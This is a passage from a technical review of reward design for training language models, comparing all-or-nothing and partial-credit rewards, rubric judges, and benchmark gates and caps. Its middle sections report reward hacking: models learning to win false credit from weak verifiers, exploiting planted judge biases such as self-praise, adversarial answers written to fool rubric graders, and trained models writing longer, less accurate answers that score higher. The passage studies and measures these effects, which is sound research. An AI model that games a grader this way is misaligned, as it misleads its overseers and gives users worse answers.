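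Under partial credit, the twelve answers that meet only part A receive a combined advantage of 3.10, more than the complete answer gets. The all-or-nothing reward makes only the complete answer more likely.

### An experiment with two constraints

Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to compare an all-or-nothing reward with partial credit of 0.5 for each constraint met. They added the same two constraints to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. A program, rather than a language model, checked the answers. Training lasted 1,000 steps, with 96 answers to each prompt.

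One pair of constraints required the answer to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, as in "Bring cold drinks early". At the start of training, the model was much more likely to meet one of these than the other. It learned only the easier one under partial credit, but learned both under the all-or-nothing reward. The other pair required exactly 13 numbers and a new line for each word. The model was initially about equally likely to meet either of these, and both rewards worked well. Two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, gave similar results.

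However, the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable on the unequal pair. According to an appendix, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome could vary even with a fixed random seed, because the hardware's calculations were not fully repeatable. A developer who can do several training runs can keep one that worked, but for a single run, partial credit is safer if learning one constraint is better than learning none.

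The appendix also describes cases in which partial credit did at least as well, although one constraint was much easier than the other at the start:

- Use every standard punctuation mark, and mention at least seven people from a list of names. The model learned both constraints under either reward.
- Start with a verb, and count from 10 to 50 but print only the multiples of 7. The model learned both quickly under partial credit and failed to learn them under the all-or-nothing reward.

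Partial credit taught one pair that includes the rule about starting with a verb but not another, so unequal starting rates can't be the whole explanation. The other constraint probably matters too. A model can add six numbers to almost any answer, but the alphabet rule affects every word, so starting with a verb does little to help an answer meet it.

### When complete answers are too rare

The main argument against all-or-nothing training is that it makes rewards sparse. Suppose part A appears in 80% of a model's answers and part B in 2%, independently. Then only 1.6% of answers contain both, and the chance that a group of 16 has no complete answer is 0.984<sup>16</sup>, or 77%. Every answer in such a group gets zero reward, so about three quarters of the computing time spent on this prompt teaches the model nothing.

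Under partial credit, only about 2% of groups have identical rewards, but most of the extra signal is about part A, which the model already meets most of the time. In 72% of groups, no answer meets part B, so partial credit can't reward it. The table shows how much the starting rates matter.

| Chance of meeting A | Chance of meeting B | Groups of 16 with a complete answer | Groups of 16 with an answer that meets B |
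|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 23% | 28% |
| 30% | 30% | 78% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 4% | 56% |

Partial credit helps a model learn part B only a little in the first row and a great deal in the last. It is most useful when every part is rare and least useful when one part is common and the other is rare. Shang and colleagues also found that a model could get stuck when one part is common and the other is rare.

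Sampling more answers also reduces sparsity. With 96 answers per prompt, the share of groups without a complete answer falls from 77% to 21% in the first case. But this requires generating six times as many answers, and generation often takes more computing time than any other part of training. In one *Rubrics to Tokens* run, it took 77% of the total.

Rewards for full satisfaction become sparser as the number of parts grows. A model that meets each of 20 criteria 80% of the time, independently, meets all of them about 1% of the time. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics with 10 to 40 criteria for instructions such as scheduling tasks. In June 2026, the best model on the paper's public leaderboard met every criterion on 40.4% of tasks, and two of the 18 models did not do so on any task.

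For this reason, they train on the fraction of required criteria met, with extra terms for bonuses and penalties. An answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria then gets a much higher reward than one that meets 15, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give both zero. After training on 1,000 prompts, a 4-billion-parameter model met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on new prompts, and its AdvancedIF score rose by 8.4 points. Partial credit can therefore teach a model a lot, but these figures only compare the model before and after training, so they don't show whether an all-or-nothing reward would have taught it more or less.

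### Switching from partial credit to full satisfaction

A developer can also start with partial credit and switch to an all-or-nothing reward once the model begins to produce complete answers. Shang and colleagues cite *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that this can work.

The study uses puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which robots carry strips of colored tape. The model writes a short program that must accept some robots and reject others, for example by accepting only tapes that contain green, green, red, blue, blue in that order. Each program is tested on several robots. Each test is one part of the requirement, and the program is correct only if it passes all of them. The researchers invented the programming language and the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions before. Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles of this type,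 even with 128 attempts at each.

Sun and colleagues trained the model in three ways:

- With an all-or-nothing reward from the start, it learned nothing, because no program ever passed every test.
- With the fraction of tests passed as the reward, it improved for about 100 steps and then leveled off, while almost no programs passed every test.
- With the fraction first and the all-or-nothing reward afterwards, it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps after the switch. Its success rate then shot up to nearly 100%.

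Partial credit alone probably leveled off because a program can pass many tests without coming close to a solution. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct. A short period of partial credit can still produce the first complete answers. The model wrote 768 programs at each step, so even a success rate of one in ten thousand would give it a complete program to learn from roughly once every 13 steps.

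The same sudden improvement occurred with a larger model, Nemotron-14B. On another type of puzzle, which Qwen3-4B could already solve occasionally, 100 steps of partial credit made the later all-or-nothing training faster and steadier. But the method failed on a harder type, where the fraction of tests passed rose a little and leveled off, and no program ever passed them all. Training first on a similar type of puzzle could replace partial credit, but only when the two types required related skills.

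### Programs that pass some of their tests

The results for partial credit are less favorable on ordinary programming problems, with or without a switch. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models on 3,521 problems. One reward was the fraction of tests a program passed, and the other was all-or-nothing. They used GRPO and a related method, RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved in a single attempt or in at least one of 16.

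| Model and method | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: fraction | 16 attempts: all-or-nothing | 16 attempts: fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the first setting, the model learned faster at the start with partial credit, but the advantage faded. By the end of training, the two rewards gave similar results for a single attempt in three of the four settings. With 16 attempts, the all-or-nothing reward was about two points better in all four settings. Partial credit also did not enable the model to solve a new set of problems. In the first setting, for 97% of the training problems, either both versions of the model could solve the problem or neither could.

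In the first setting, Li and colleagues also tried giving more weight to difficult tests, which did not help. In another variation, they used the fraction of tests passed as the reward for the first 256 of 768 steps, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. This gave 40.6% for one attempt and 57.8% for 16, almost exactly the same as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

Partial credit did give the models plenty of feedback. Among the groups whose rewards were not all identical, 77.5% contained at least three different rewards. But the fraction of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. Suppose the task is to decide whether a route between two cities exists. A program that always prints "no" passes every test in which there is no route. A program that uses the right method but misreads the first line of the input may fail every test, although one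 small change would fix it. When no program in a group is fully correct, rewards like these produce conflicting updates to the model that largely cancel out.

The two studies of switching probably reached different results because their models started with different abilities. The puzzle model at first never produced a complete answer, so it couldn't learn from an all-or-nothing reward until partial credit had trained it to produce some. The programming models could already solve many of their problems. The AdvancedIF result also fits this explanation, since Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion in about half of the benchmark's conversations before training.

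None of the direct comparisons from 2026 used a model with more than 7 billion parameters. A stronger model produces more complete answers to the same prompts, so it earns an all-or-nothing reward more often, but developers usually train stronger models on harder tasks.

Before training, a developer can measure how sparse the reward will be by sampling answers to each prompt. A group of 16 answers has an even chance of containing a complete one if the model produces complete answers about 4% of the time. For a group of 96, the figure is 0.7%. A developer could use partial credit only for prompts below the level for the chosen group size, and stop using it once they rise above that level. Shang and colleagues suggest studying rewards that vary by prompt and over the course of training.

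## How optimized models exploit false credit

A judge that occasionally passes a reply with a missing part does little harm in a single evaluation. But in training, the model writes thousands of replies, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that earned undeserved credit more likely. AdvancedIF and the other comparisons of partial credit with all-or-nothing rewards didn't measure false credit, but other studies from 2026 did by having stronger judges regrade the same answers. False credit grew during training when the original judge was weak, and the most common mistake was overlooking a missing part.

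### False credit during training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. A judge, which they call the verifier, ruled on every criterion, and the reward was the weighted fraction of criteria met. They instructed the verifier to fail a criterion if any part was missing. A reference panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers with the same rubrics and instructions, but its verdicts did not affect training.

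The training used two verifiers. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts when both graded the untrained model's answers. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the model answered the same 300 test prompts again. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit, having rejected them at the previous check. They define the exploitation rate as

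(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

If the verifier newly credits three criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects one of them, the exploitation rate is 33%. A criterion that even one panel judge accepts doesn't count as exploited, so the measure is conservative.

| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
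|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical training, about two thirds of the weak verifier's new credit was for criteria that every panel judge considered unmet. The rate also rose by about 25 points for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

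The medical model also got worse on other measures, so the rising rate may not just reflect a slowdown in real improvement that left false credit as a larger share of what was new. On HealthBench, which a different judge graded, the model's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6. Mahmoud and colleagues did only one training run in each setting, so they can't say how much these results would vary between runs.

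The model could already meet many more of the medical criteria when the rubric was in its prompt. The panel judged that the untrained model met 75% of them by weight this way, while training with the weak verifier never got it above 38% without the rubric.

Grading with a panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. A shrinking gap suggests the model has learned to meet the rubric's requirements without seeing them. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak verifier's own scores kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so they did not indicate when to stop training.

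In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a different model and a different strong judge. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on the hardest HealthBench questions. GPT-4o-mini's score for the model climbed to 72%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Late in training, GPT-4o-mini gave credit where Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not on about 40% of all criteria. The opposite error occurred on no more than about 3%.

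Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns credit every time. With half the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. However, false credit in medicine fell only from 40.4% of criteria to 37.2%.

### Which requirements judges overlook

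Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases of false credit from their four main runs. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence about why the verifier had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into six types. The examples in the table are invented, and two of the smaller shares (3.1% and 8.3%) are calculated from the totals.

| Type of mistake | Share | Example of what the verifier credits |
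|---|---|---|
| One part is missing | 32.9% | "Stop the ibuprofen," with no advice to call a doctor |
| A list is too short | 3.1% | Two warning signs when the criterion requires three |
| The reply only implies the content | 17.9% | "Your doctor knows your history," as advice to call |
| The reason or qualifier is missing | 16.6% | Advice to stop, with no mention of bleeding |
| The reply gives a related idea instead | 8.3% | Advice to ask a pharmacist instead of a doctor |
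| Only the topic matches | 21.1% | A general remark about blood thinner safety |

The first two types together make up the 36.0% that Mahmoud and colleagues call "partial compound". Cases with a missing reason or qualifier bring the total to 52.6%, though some of those criteria may not be compound in the sense used here.

The weak verifier gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was similar for both and hardly changed during training. The model evidently produced more answers of the kinds that the verifier already misjudged, rather than discovering a special trick for compound criteria.

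These figures are shares of mistakes, so they don't show how often a verifier wrongly passes a compound criterion. That rate depends on how many of the unmet criteria were compound. If a fifth of them were, a 36% share would mean the verifier was more than twice as likely to give false credit on a compound criterion as on any other. If half were, it would be only a little more than half as likely.

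The labels also come from models. GPT-5.4 was prompted to name the structural requirement that the verifier had failed to enforce and to leave out the subject matter. The prompt's wording may have favored explanations such as "it accepted one part of two" over "it misunderstood the medicine".

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. Agreement with the experts, measured by macro F1, was between 79 and 81 for the panel members, 80 for GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier, and 76 in medicine and 75 in science for GPT-4o-mini. The strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the 15% to 28% of its new credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. However, the experts graded answers from older models, and judges may make different mistakes on answers from models trained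 to raise judges' scores.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether splitting the criteria would have prevented any of this. A verifier that scored the missing part separately might still credit it for another reason, for example because the reply implies it. At least 47% of the cases were mistakes about a single claim, which splitting does not address.

### Credit that survives deletion

Removing the required content from an answer is a more direct test of whether a judge checks for it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) applied this test to 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each answer. One lacked everything the criterion required but kept the general statements, while the other kept the required content but lost general statements. The table shows how often a judge that had credited the original answer also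 credited the edited copy.

| Judge | Required content removed | General statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The second column is a useful baseline because answers lost credit 5% to 7% of the time even after a harmless edit. Removing the required content lowered the share of answers that kept credit by only another 11 points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 points for GPT-5.4-mini.

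These results probably overstate how often the judges overlook a deletion. The answers came from training, where judges had already been giving false credit, so some may never have contained the required content, leaving nothing relevant to delete. The test also removed all of the required content rather than the content for one part of a compound criterion. Still, a judge that passes an answer with none of the required content is unlikely to be strict about one with half of it.

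Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit". In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The criterion requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit.

A single mistake like this can reverse the direction of a GRPO update. Suppose four replies score 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and the first reply's score includes 0.3 for a question it never asked. The first reply is above the average of 0.6, so training makes it more likely. Without the false credit, it would score 0.4, below the corrected average of 0.525, and training would make it less likely.

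Their remedy asks the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and gives credit equal to the lowest:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support).

Satisfaction is whether the reply meets the requirement, coverage is whether it contains the required information or action, and support is whether evidence backs its claims. For example, a reply that gives the wrong number of patients in a study covers the point but doesn't satisfy a criterion that requires the correct number. If the judge gives the ibuprofen reply 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.3 for coverage because it never mentions bleeding, the reply's final score is 0.3.

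Taking the minimum doesn't help if the judge is generous on all three questions, because the reply will still pass. Fan and Yoon therefore add a check that does not depend on the judge's reading of the criterion. A small model sees only the reply and tries to answer multiple-choice questions about facts that the reply should contain, such as why the patient should stop taking ibuprofen. Fan and Yoon discard any question that the small model can answer without the reply.

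The full method also rewrites unclear criteria and adjusts their weights during training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 13.0 on the accuracy measure of the hard HealthBench questions, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the coverage and support checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, while keeping the original criteria and weights throughout training lowered it by 3.2. Each setting was trained only once, so the 1.2-point difference could be chance. The comparison also measures answer quality rather than how much false credit remained.

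### Planted biases and deliberate attacks

When a model's reward rises for several reasons at once, it's hard to tell which weakness in the judge the model has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by planting a known bias. Its testbed, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades the answer normally, and the other adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. CHERRL records the two rewards separately, so researchers can see when the model starts to collect the bonus without improving its answers.

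Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The timing seemed to depend on whether the feature appeared in good answers from the beginning, though six runs are too few to establish a rule. In the three runs where the feature was about equally common in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, exploitation began between steps 68 and 116. In the two runs where the feature was much more common in bad answers, exploitation began after step 450.

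Exploitation could also undo the benefits of training. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. It scored 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues didn't test compound criteria. The biases they studied all reward something extra in the answer, whereas false credit on a compound criterion rewards an omission. If their finding about timing extends to omissions, a model should learn to exploit this weakness early in training, because replies that meet one part and leave out another are already common before training begins, and many are otherwise good.

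A developer can also look for weaknesses before training. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, had one language model write answers designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model graded the answers from 0 to 10. An attack succeeded if its answer scored at least 7 and a third model, which did not see the grades, confirmed that it was a real exploit. The success rate was 46.4% against criteria that their method had derived from people's preferences between pairs of answers.

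The researchers then had a model revise the criteria that attackers had exploited. The model could split a criterion, cap the score, state what should not earn credit, or say that strength on one point can't make up for failure on another. The attackers' success rate fell to 36.0%, and the judges agreed with each other almost as well as before. When the researchers accepted revisions that made the judges less consistent, the rate fell to 29.9%. These results combine all the kinds of revision, so they don't show how much splitting contributed.

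Agreement between judges was a poor guide to how easily attackers could fool them. Judges that all overlook the same missing part will still agree with each other. Attacks succeeded 52% of the time on a set of criteria with an agreement of 0.56 (Krippendorff's alpha), but only 30% of the time on another set with an agreement of 0.32.

Criteria that other models rated as clear and limited to one behavior weren't consistently harder to exploit. The success rates are uncertain because human annotators confirmed only 73% of the exploits a third model identified. Roy and colleagues didn't train a model on the revised criteria, so it's unknown whether a model in training would find the same weaknesses as a deliberate attacker.

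### The reward for adding the second part

A model that already meets part A of a requirement has less reason to add part B if it can earn most of the reward without it. How much B is worth depends on both the scoring rule and the judge's mistakes. As in the example of splitting a criterion, suppose the judge rejects 7% of met parts and credits 10% of unmet ones, and makes these mistakes independently. When it gives a single verdict on the whole requirement, suppose it also rejects 7% of complete replies, but passes 40% of replies that meet only A. Adding B then raises the expected reward by

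- 0.93 − 0.40 = 0.53 with a whole verdict;
- (0.93 + 0.93)/2 − (0.93 + 0.10)/2 = 0.42 with an average of the two parts;
- 0.93 × 0.93 − 0.93 × 0.10 = 0.77 if both parts must pass.

The table shows the expected reward for each reply, on the further assumption that a whole verdict passes 10% of replies with neither part.

| | Whole verdict | Averaged parts | Both parts must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
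| Meets neither part | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Meets only A | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Meets both parts | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Gain from adding A first | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Gain from then adding B | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.77 |

Giving credit only when both parts are met gives the model the most reason to finish a half-complete reply, but almost no reason to go from meeting neither part to meeting one. Averaging credits each part equally, so even with perfect verdicts, meeting the second part adds only 0.5. Mehta and colleagues warn that partial credit can also go to answers that are confidently wrong. For example, a reply that explains the bleeding risk but tells the patient to keep taking ibuprofen would earn about half the reward.

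The most important assumption is that the judge passes 40% of the replies that meet only A. If it passes fewer than 16% of them, the whole verdict gives the largest reward for adding B. Between 16% and 52%, the whole verdict's reward falls between those of the other two methods. Above 52%, its reward is the smallest, and splitting the requirement helps even if the parts are averaged.

Nobody has measured this percentage for compound criteria, but figures from Mahmoud and colleagues allow a rough estimate of a judge's errors on criteria in general. In medicine, 10.3% of all GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the untrained model's answers were false credit and 6.8% were false rejections. That model met about 29% of the criteria by weight. If it also met about 29% by number, GPT-4o-mini credited about 15% of unmet criteria and rejected about 23% of met ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures are about 7%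 and 11%.

The relative difference between averaging the parts and requiring all of them to pass grows with the number of parts. With three parts, meeting the last one adds 0.28 to the score under averaging and 0.72 if all must pass. With ten parts, it adds 0.08 and 0.43, and the second figure is lower than with three parts because there are more chances for a false rejection.

A larger difference in reward doesn't necessarily make GRPO favor a complete reply more strongly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so multiplying every reward in the group by the same number doesn't change the advantages, as Yang and colleagues prove. If verdicts are perfect and every reply in a group meets either A alone or both parts, averaging and the all-parts rule give the same advantages, even though adding B earns 0.5 under averaging and 1 under the all-parts rule.

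When the judge is imperfect, the gain has to be compared with the spread of the rewards. The table shows the difference in average advantage between complete replies and replies that meet only A, in a large group made up of just these two kinds.

| Share of complete replies | Whole verdict | Averaged parts | Both parts must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.12 | 1.48 | 1.55 |
| One in sixteen | 1.07 | 1.88 | 2.22 |

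Averaging now does better than the whole verdict. When half the replies are complete, averaging does almost as well as requiring both parts, and the whole verdict would have to pass fewer than about 20% of the replies that meet only A, rather than 52%, to match it. However, if the requirement is only one of 20 or 30 criteria, the other criteria produce most of the spread, so the original gains of 0.53, 0.42 and 0.77 are a better guide. They are also a better guide for Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

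The calculation also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, which is unlikely, and that training doesn't change how often they occur. The second assumption is even less likely to hold, because a model in training learns to write replies that the judge gets wrong. If false credit on a missing part rises from 10% to 40%, adding B is worth only 0.27 under averaging and 0.49 if both parts must pass. Splitting still gives the model some reason to add B, but much less than at the start.

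### When the rubric rewards worse answers

A model can also score well without false credit, by meeting a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this in the medical model they had trained with the strong verifier. They had the same three panel models compare its answers with the untrained model's, with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

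The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, at an average of 5,778 characters. They covered more of the rubrics' requirements but also contained more false claims.

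Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of the rubrics explains much of this. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require an answer to avoid errors or other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the trained model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer and rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

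This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second model on rubrics with more penalties. They also instructed the judges working without a rubric to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. The judges might have rated the trained model more favorably without that instruction.

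*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a different prompt and got a similar result in medicine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the comparisons where it chose a winner, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In writing, however, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. In science they disagreed, apparently because one gave more weight to the longer answers' completeness. Training on rubrics therefore doesn't always make answers worse overall, and which answer is better depends partly on how much the reader dislikes length.

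A better rule for scoring compound criteria can't solve this problem, because it applies only to what the criteria cover. Suppose a chatbot tells the patient to stop the ibuprofen, explains the bleeding risk and says to call her doctor today. It then adds 20 paragraphs about knee exercises and recommends a supplement that also increases bleeding. The reply gets full credit for the ibuprofen requirement whether the grader uses a whole verdict, an average, a minimum or the all-parts rule. It loses points for the supplement only if a criterion forbids dangerous advice.

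*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a criterion to every rubric requiring the reply to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. When the reward was a sum of separate criteria, this raised the trained model's score on physicians' criteria not used in training from 26.0 to 34.2. When the judge gave one verdict on each group of related criteria, the score rose from 36.8 to 43.1. Some improvement was to be expected, since the new criterion requires nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria.

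### Training on the same criteria under different rules

No published experiment appears to have compared how much models exploit the judge when trained on the same compound criteria under three scoring methods: a single verdict on the whole criterion, an average of its parts, and credit only when every part is met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics in several ways, three times each, and tested the resulting models on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set is specific to each question and resembles the training rubrics. The other, the physicians' set, checks whether the reply makes the right decision for the patient and states it clearly.

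| Reward | Question-specific criteria | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, one verdict per group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, full credit or none | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups, four levels of credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |

Training on the sum of separate criteria raised the first score and cut the second by more than half, which is exploitation in the sense used here. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. A single overall rating did about as well, so the benefit doesn't depend on requiring every criterion in a group. All the trained models remained far below the untrained one on the physicians' criteria. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of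 the 11.2 points lost in training on a similar measure.

The study also tested the rewards by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100 when the judge scored each criterion separately, but lowered it by 0.3 when the judge gave one verdict per group. Partly meeting a criterion raised the reward by 2.2 points with separate criteria and 1.1 with groups. Paraphrasing the answer, which should have no effect, raised both by 1.1. Partly meeting a criterion therefore raised the grouped reward no more than paraphrasing did, and raised the reward with separate criteria by only about a point more.

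These results don't settle how to score a compound criterion, though they seem to favor whole verdicts over separate ones. The groups combined criteria that a rubric had listed separately, which is the reverse of splitting one criterion into parts. Nobody tested giving every part its own verdict and having a program require them all to pass. Grouping also cut the number of items the judge scored from 20 or 30 to between two and five, and gave each item more weight.

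The physicians' criteria measure answer quality, which false credit can affect only indirectly. For the model trained on separate criteria, the study also reports how often a judge from the same family as the training judge passed a physicians' criterion that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected. This happened on 27.5% of the criteria before training and on 44% to 46% afterwards. Comparing this figure across the three scoring methods (whole verdicts, averaged parts and the all-parts rule), with the same compound criteria and total weights, would show which one leaves a model the least to exploit.

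## Gates, caps and minimums

Several recent benchmarks and training methods treat some parts of a requirement as essential and give partial credit for the rest. They differ mainly in how much a reply loses when an essential part is missing.

### A gate followed by an average

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web research tasks, uses a rule called gate-then-average. One task asks an AI agent to find five pieces of furniture on IKEA's website within a budget. The rubric is a tree with yes-or-no checks at the bottom, and a program works upward, combining the items under each heading into one score. Each item is either critical or non-critical. The score for a heading is:

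- 0 if any critical item scores below 1;
- otherwise, the average of the non-critical items;
- 1 if every critical item scores 1 and there are no non-critical items.

The budget is a critical check at the top of the tree, so an agent that overspends scores zero for the whole task. The five pieces of furniture are non-critical, and each is worth a fifth of the score. All the checks on the wardrobe are critical, but they are near the bottom of the tree, so an agent that fails one of them loses only the wardrobe's fifth and can still score 0.8. How much an agent loses by failing a gate therefore depends on how high the gate is in the tree.

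If critical and non-critical items appear together, passing a critical item adds nothing to the average, so an agent that stays within the budget but finds no suitable furniture scores zero. Some items also depend on earlier ones. When an agent has to find a research paper and then its first author's email address, it gets no credit for the address if the paper is wrong. Rationale scoring in the nursing exam treats a wrong cause in much the same way.

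The benchmark reports two scores. Partial completion is the average score over all tasks, and the success rate is the share of tasks with a score of exactly 1. The best system in 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research, had a partial completion of 0.54 and a success rate of 0.28. Three weaker systems all had a partial completion of 0.26, but their success rates ranged from 0.06 to 0.11, a difference that partial completion alone would not have shown.

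*Mind2Web 2* tested the accuracy of its judge but did not compare its rule with others. A human evaluator disagreed with the judge on 35 of 720 yes-or-no checks. A second reviewer found that the evaluator was wrong on 27 of these and the judge on seven, while the remaining disagreement came from conflicting sources.

### Softer gates, caps and vetoes

Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, found the gate too harsh for their benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks. In their example, an agent has to add a fourth virtual processor to a diagram. It draws the new circle, but puts it in the wrong place and doesn't update a related diagram. The gate would give this attempt zero, so they use a different formula:

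score = max(0, *C* − 0.3 × (1 − *N*)),

where *C* is the average of the critical items and *N* the average of the non-critical ones. If all the items are of one kind, the score is their plain average.

Critical items now earn credit in proportion, while non-critical items can only take credit away, up to 0.3. The asymmetry matters because an agent that does nothing passes any check for unwanted changes to the slides, so a flat average would reward it. Under the formula, that agent scores zero because *C* is zero.

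To test their rubrics, Gandhi and colleagues had annotators create two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks, covering four levels of completion. The rubric scores correlated with these levels at 0.77 (Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely). All the attempts with no progress scored zero, and 89% of the perfect ones scored 1. Scores fell in the expected range for only 44% of attempts with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress. The test covers the checks and the formula together, so it doesn't show whether the softer formula matches people's judgment better than the original gate.

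Coding agents face both caps and gates in a benchmark of 100 programming tasks by Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. Each task has weighted criteria, and its author marks the must-pass ones as blockers. If the weighted total is *S*, the score is

- 0 if a gate fails;
- the smaller of *S* and a cap, for example 0.60, if a blocker fails;
- *S* otherwise.

Gates are for conditions such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. Blockers are for essential properties of the requested change, and a program that lacks one of these properties may still contain useful work.

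Vrdoljak and colleagues also measured how these rules affected scores. Of 3,495 runs, failed blockers capped 274 (7.8%) and failed gates reduced 80 (2.3%) to zero. With neither rule, the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, would have gained 3.7 points out of 100 and the others between 1.1 and 2.9, and the ranking would not have changed. The gates made almost no difference for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max, because the runs they set to zero would have scored about zero anyway. Partial credit had a larger effect. The four weakest models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs but averaged between 32.2 and 40.0 points.

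A gate can change a ranking when there are few tasks. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 11 professional projects and gave zero to any final package with a fatal fault. Two of the 77 scores were zero, apparently for this reason. One was Kimi K3's score on a refinancing project, where the other systems scored between 28 and 42. If Kimi K3 had scored 28, its average would have risen from 59.4 to 62.0, and it would have ranked third instead of fourth.

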